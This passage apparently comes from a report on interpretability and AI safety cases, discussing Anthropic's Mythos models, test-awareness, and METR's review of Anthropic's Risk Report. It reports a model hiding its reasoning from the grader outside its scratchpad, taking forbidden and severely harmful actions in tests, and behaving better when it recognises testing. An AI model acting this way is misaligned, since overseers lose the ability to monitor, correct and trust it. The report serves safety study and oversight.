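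An earlier model, Mythos Preview, better shows what internal tools can add. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic found features related to concealment and manipulation that were active during forbidden actions. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the system grading it but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, so someone reading only the scratchpad would have missed it. Nearly all the severe incidents with that model involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

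Internal methods can also make behavioural tests more informative. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering of the model's internal values worked better than more complex methods. He argues that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on such concrete tasks instead of aiming for complete understanding.

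### Explanation before and after the fact

None of this work used knowledge of a deployed model's mechanism to predict an unsafe behaviour before someone had observed it. Qi and colleagues explained attacks that were already known. The patch for repeated words came after researchers had discovered that repetition made models diverge, and mechanistic anomaly detection has been tested mainly on faults that researchers planted themselves.

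In the 2026 incidents, the internal analysis came after the harm. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but its pre-release audits gave no sign of anything this severe. The investigators searched the training data and found no single root cause. No earlier test had combined signs of a simulation with signs of reality in a task that had no permitted solution. The investigators have since added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case, so the result may not show how they would behave on real systems.

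A developer who cannot use a model's mechanism to predict where it will misbehave has to argue for its safety in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines claims about the models' abilities, their training, the results of alignment tests and the safeguards around them. It rates as "very unlikely" any severe misalignment that is unknown and present in all contexts. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims instead that the expected harm is low. It lists as a limitation that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

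*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave the judgement of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Limited capabilities would offer less protection as models improved, even if their behaviour got no worse. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

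The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions before publication. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
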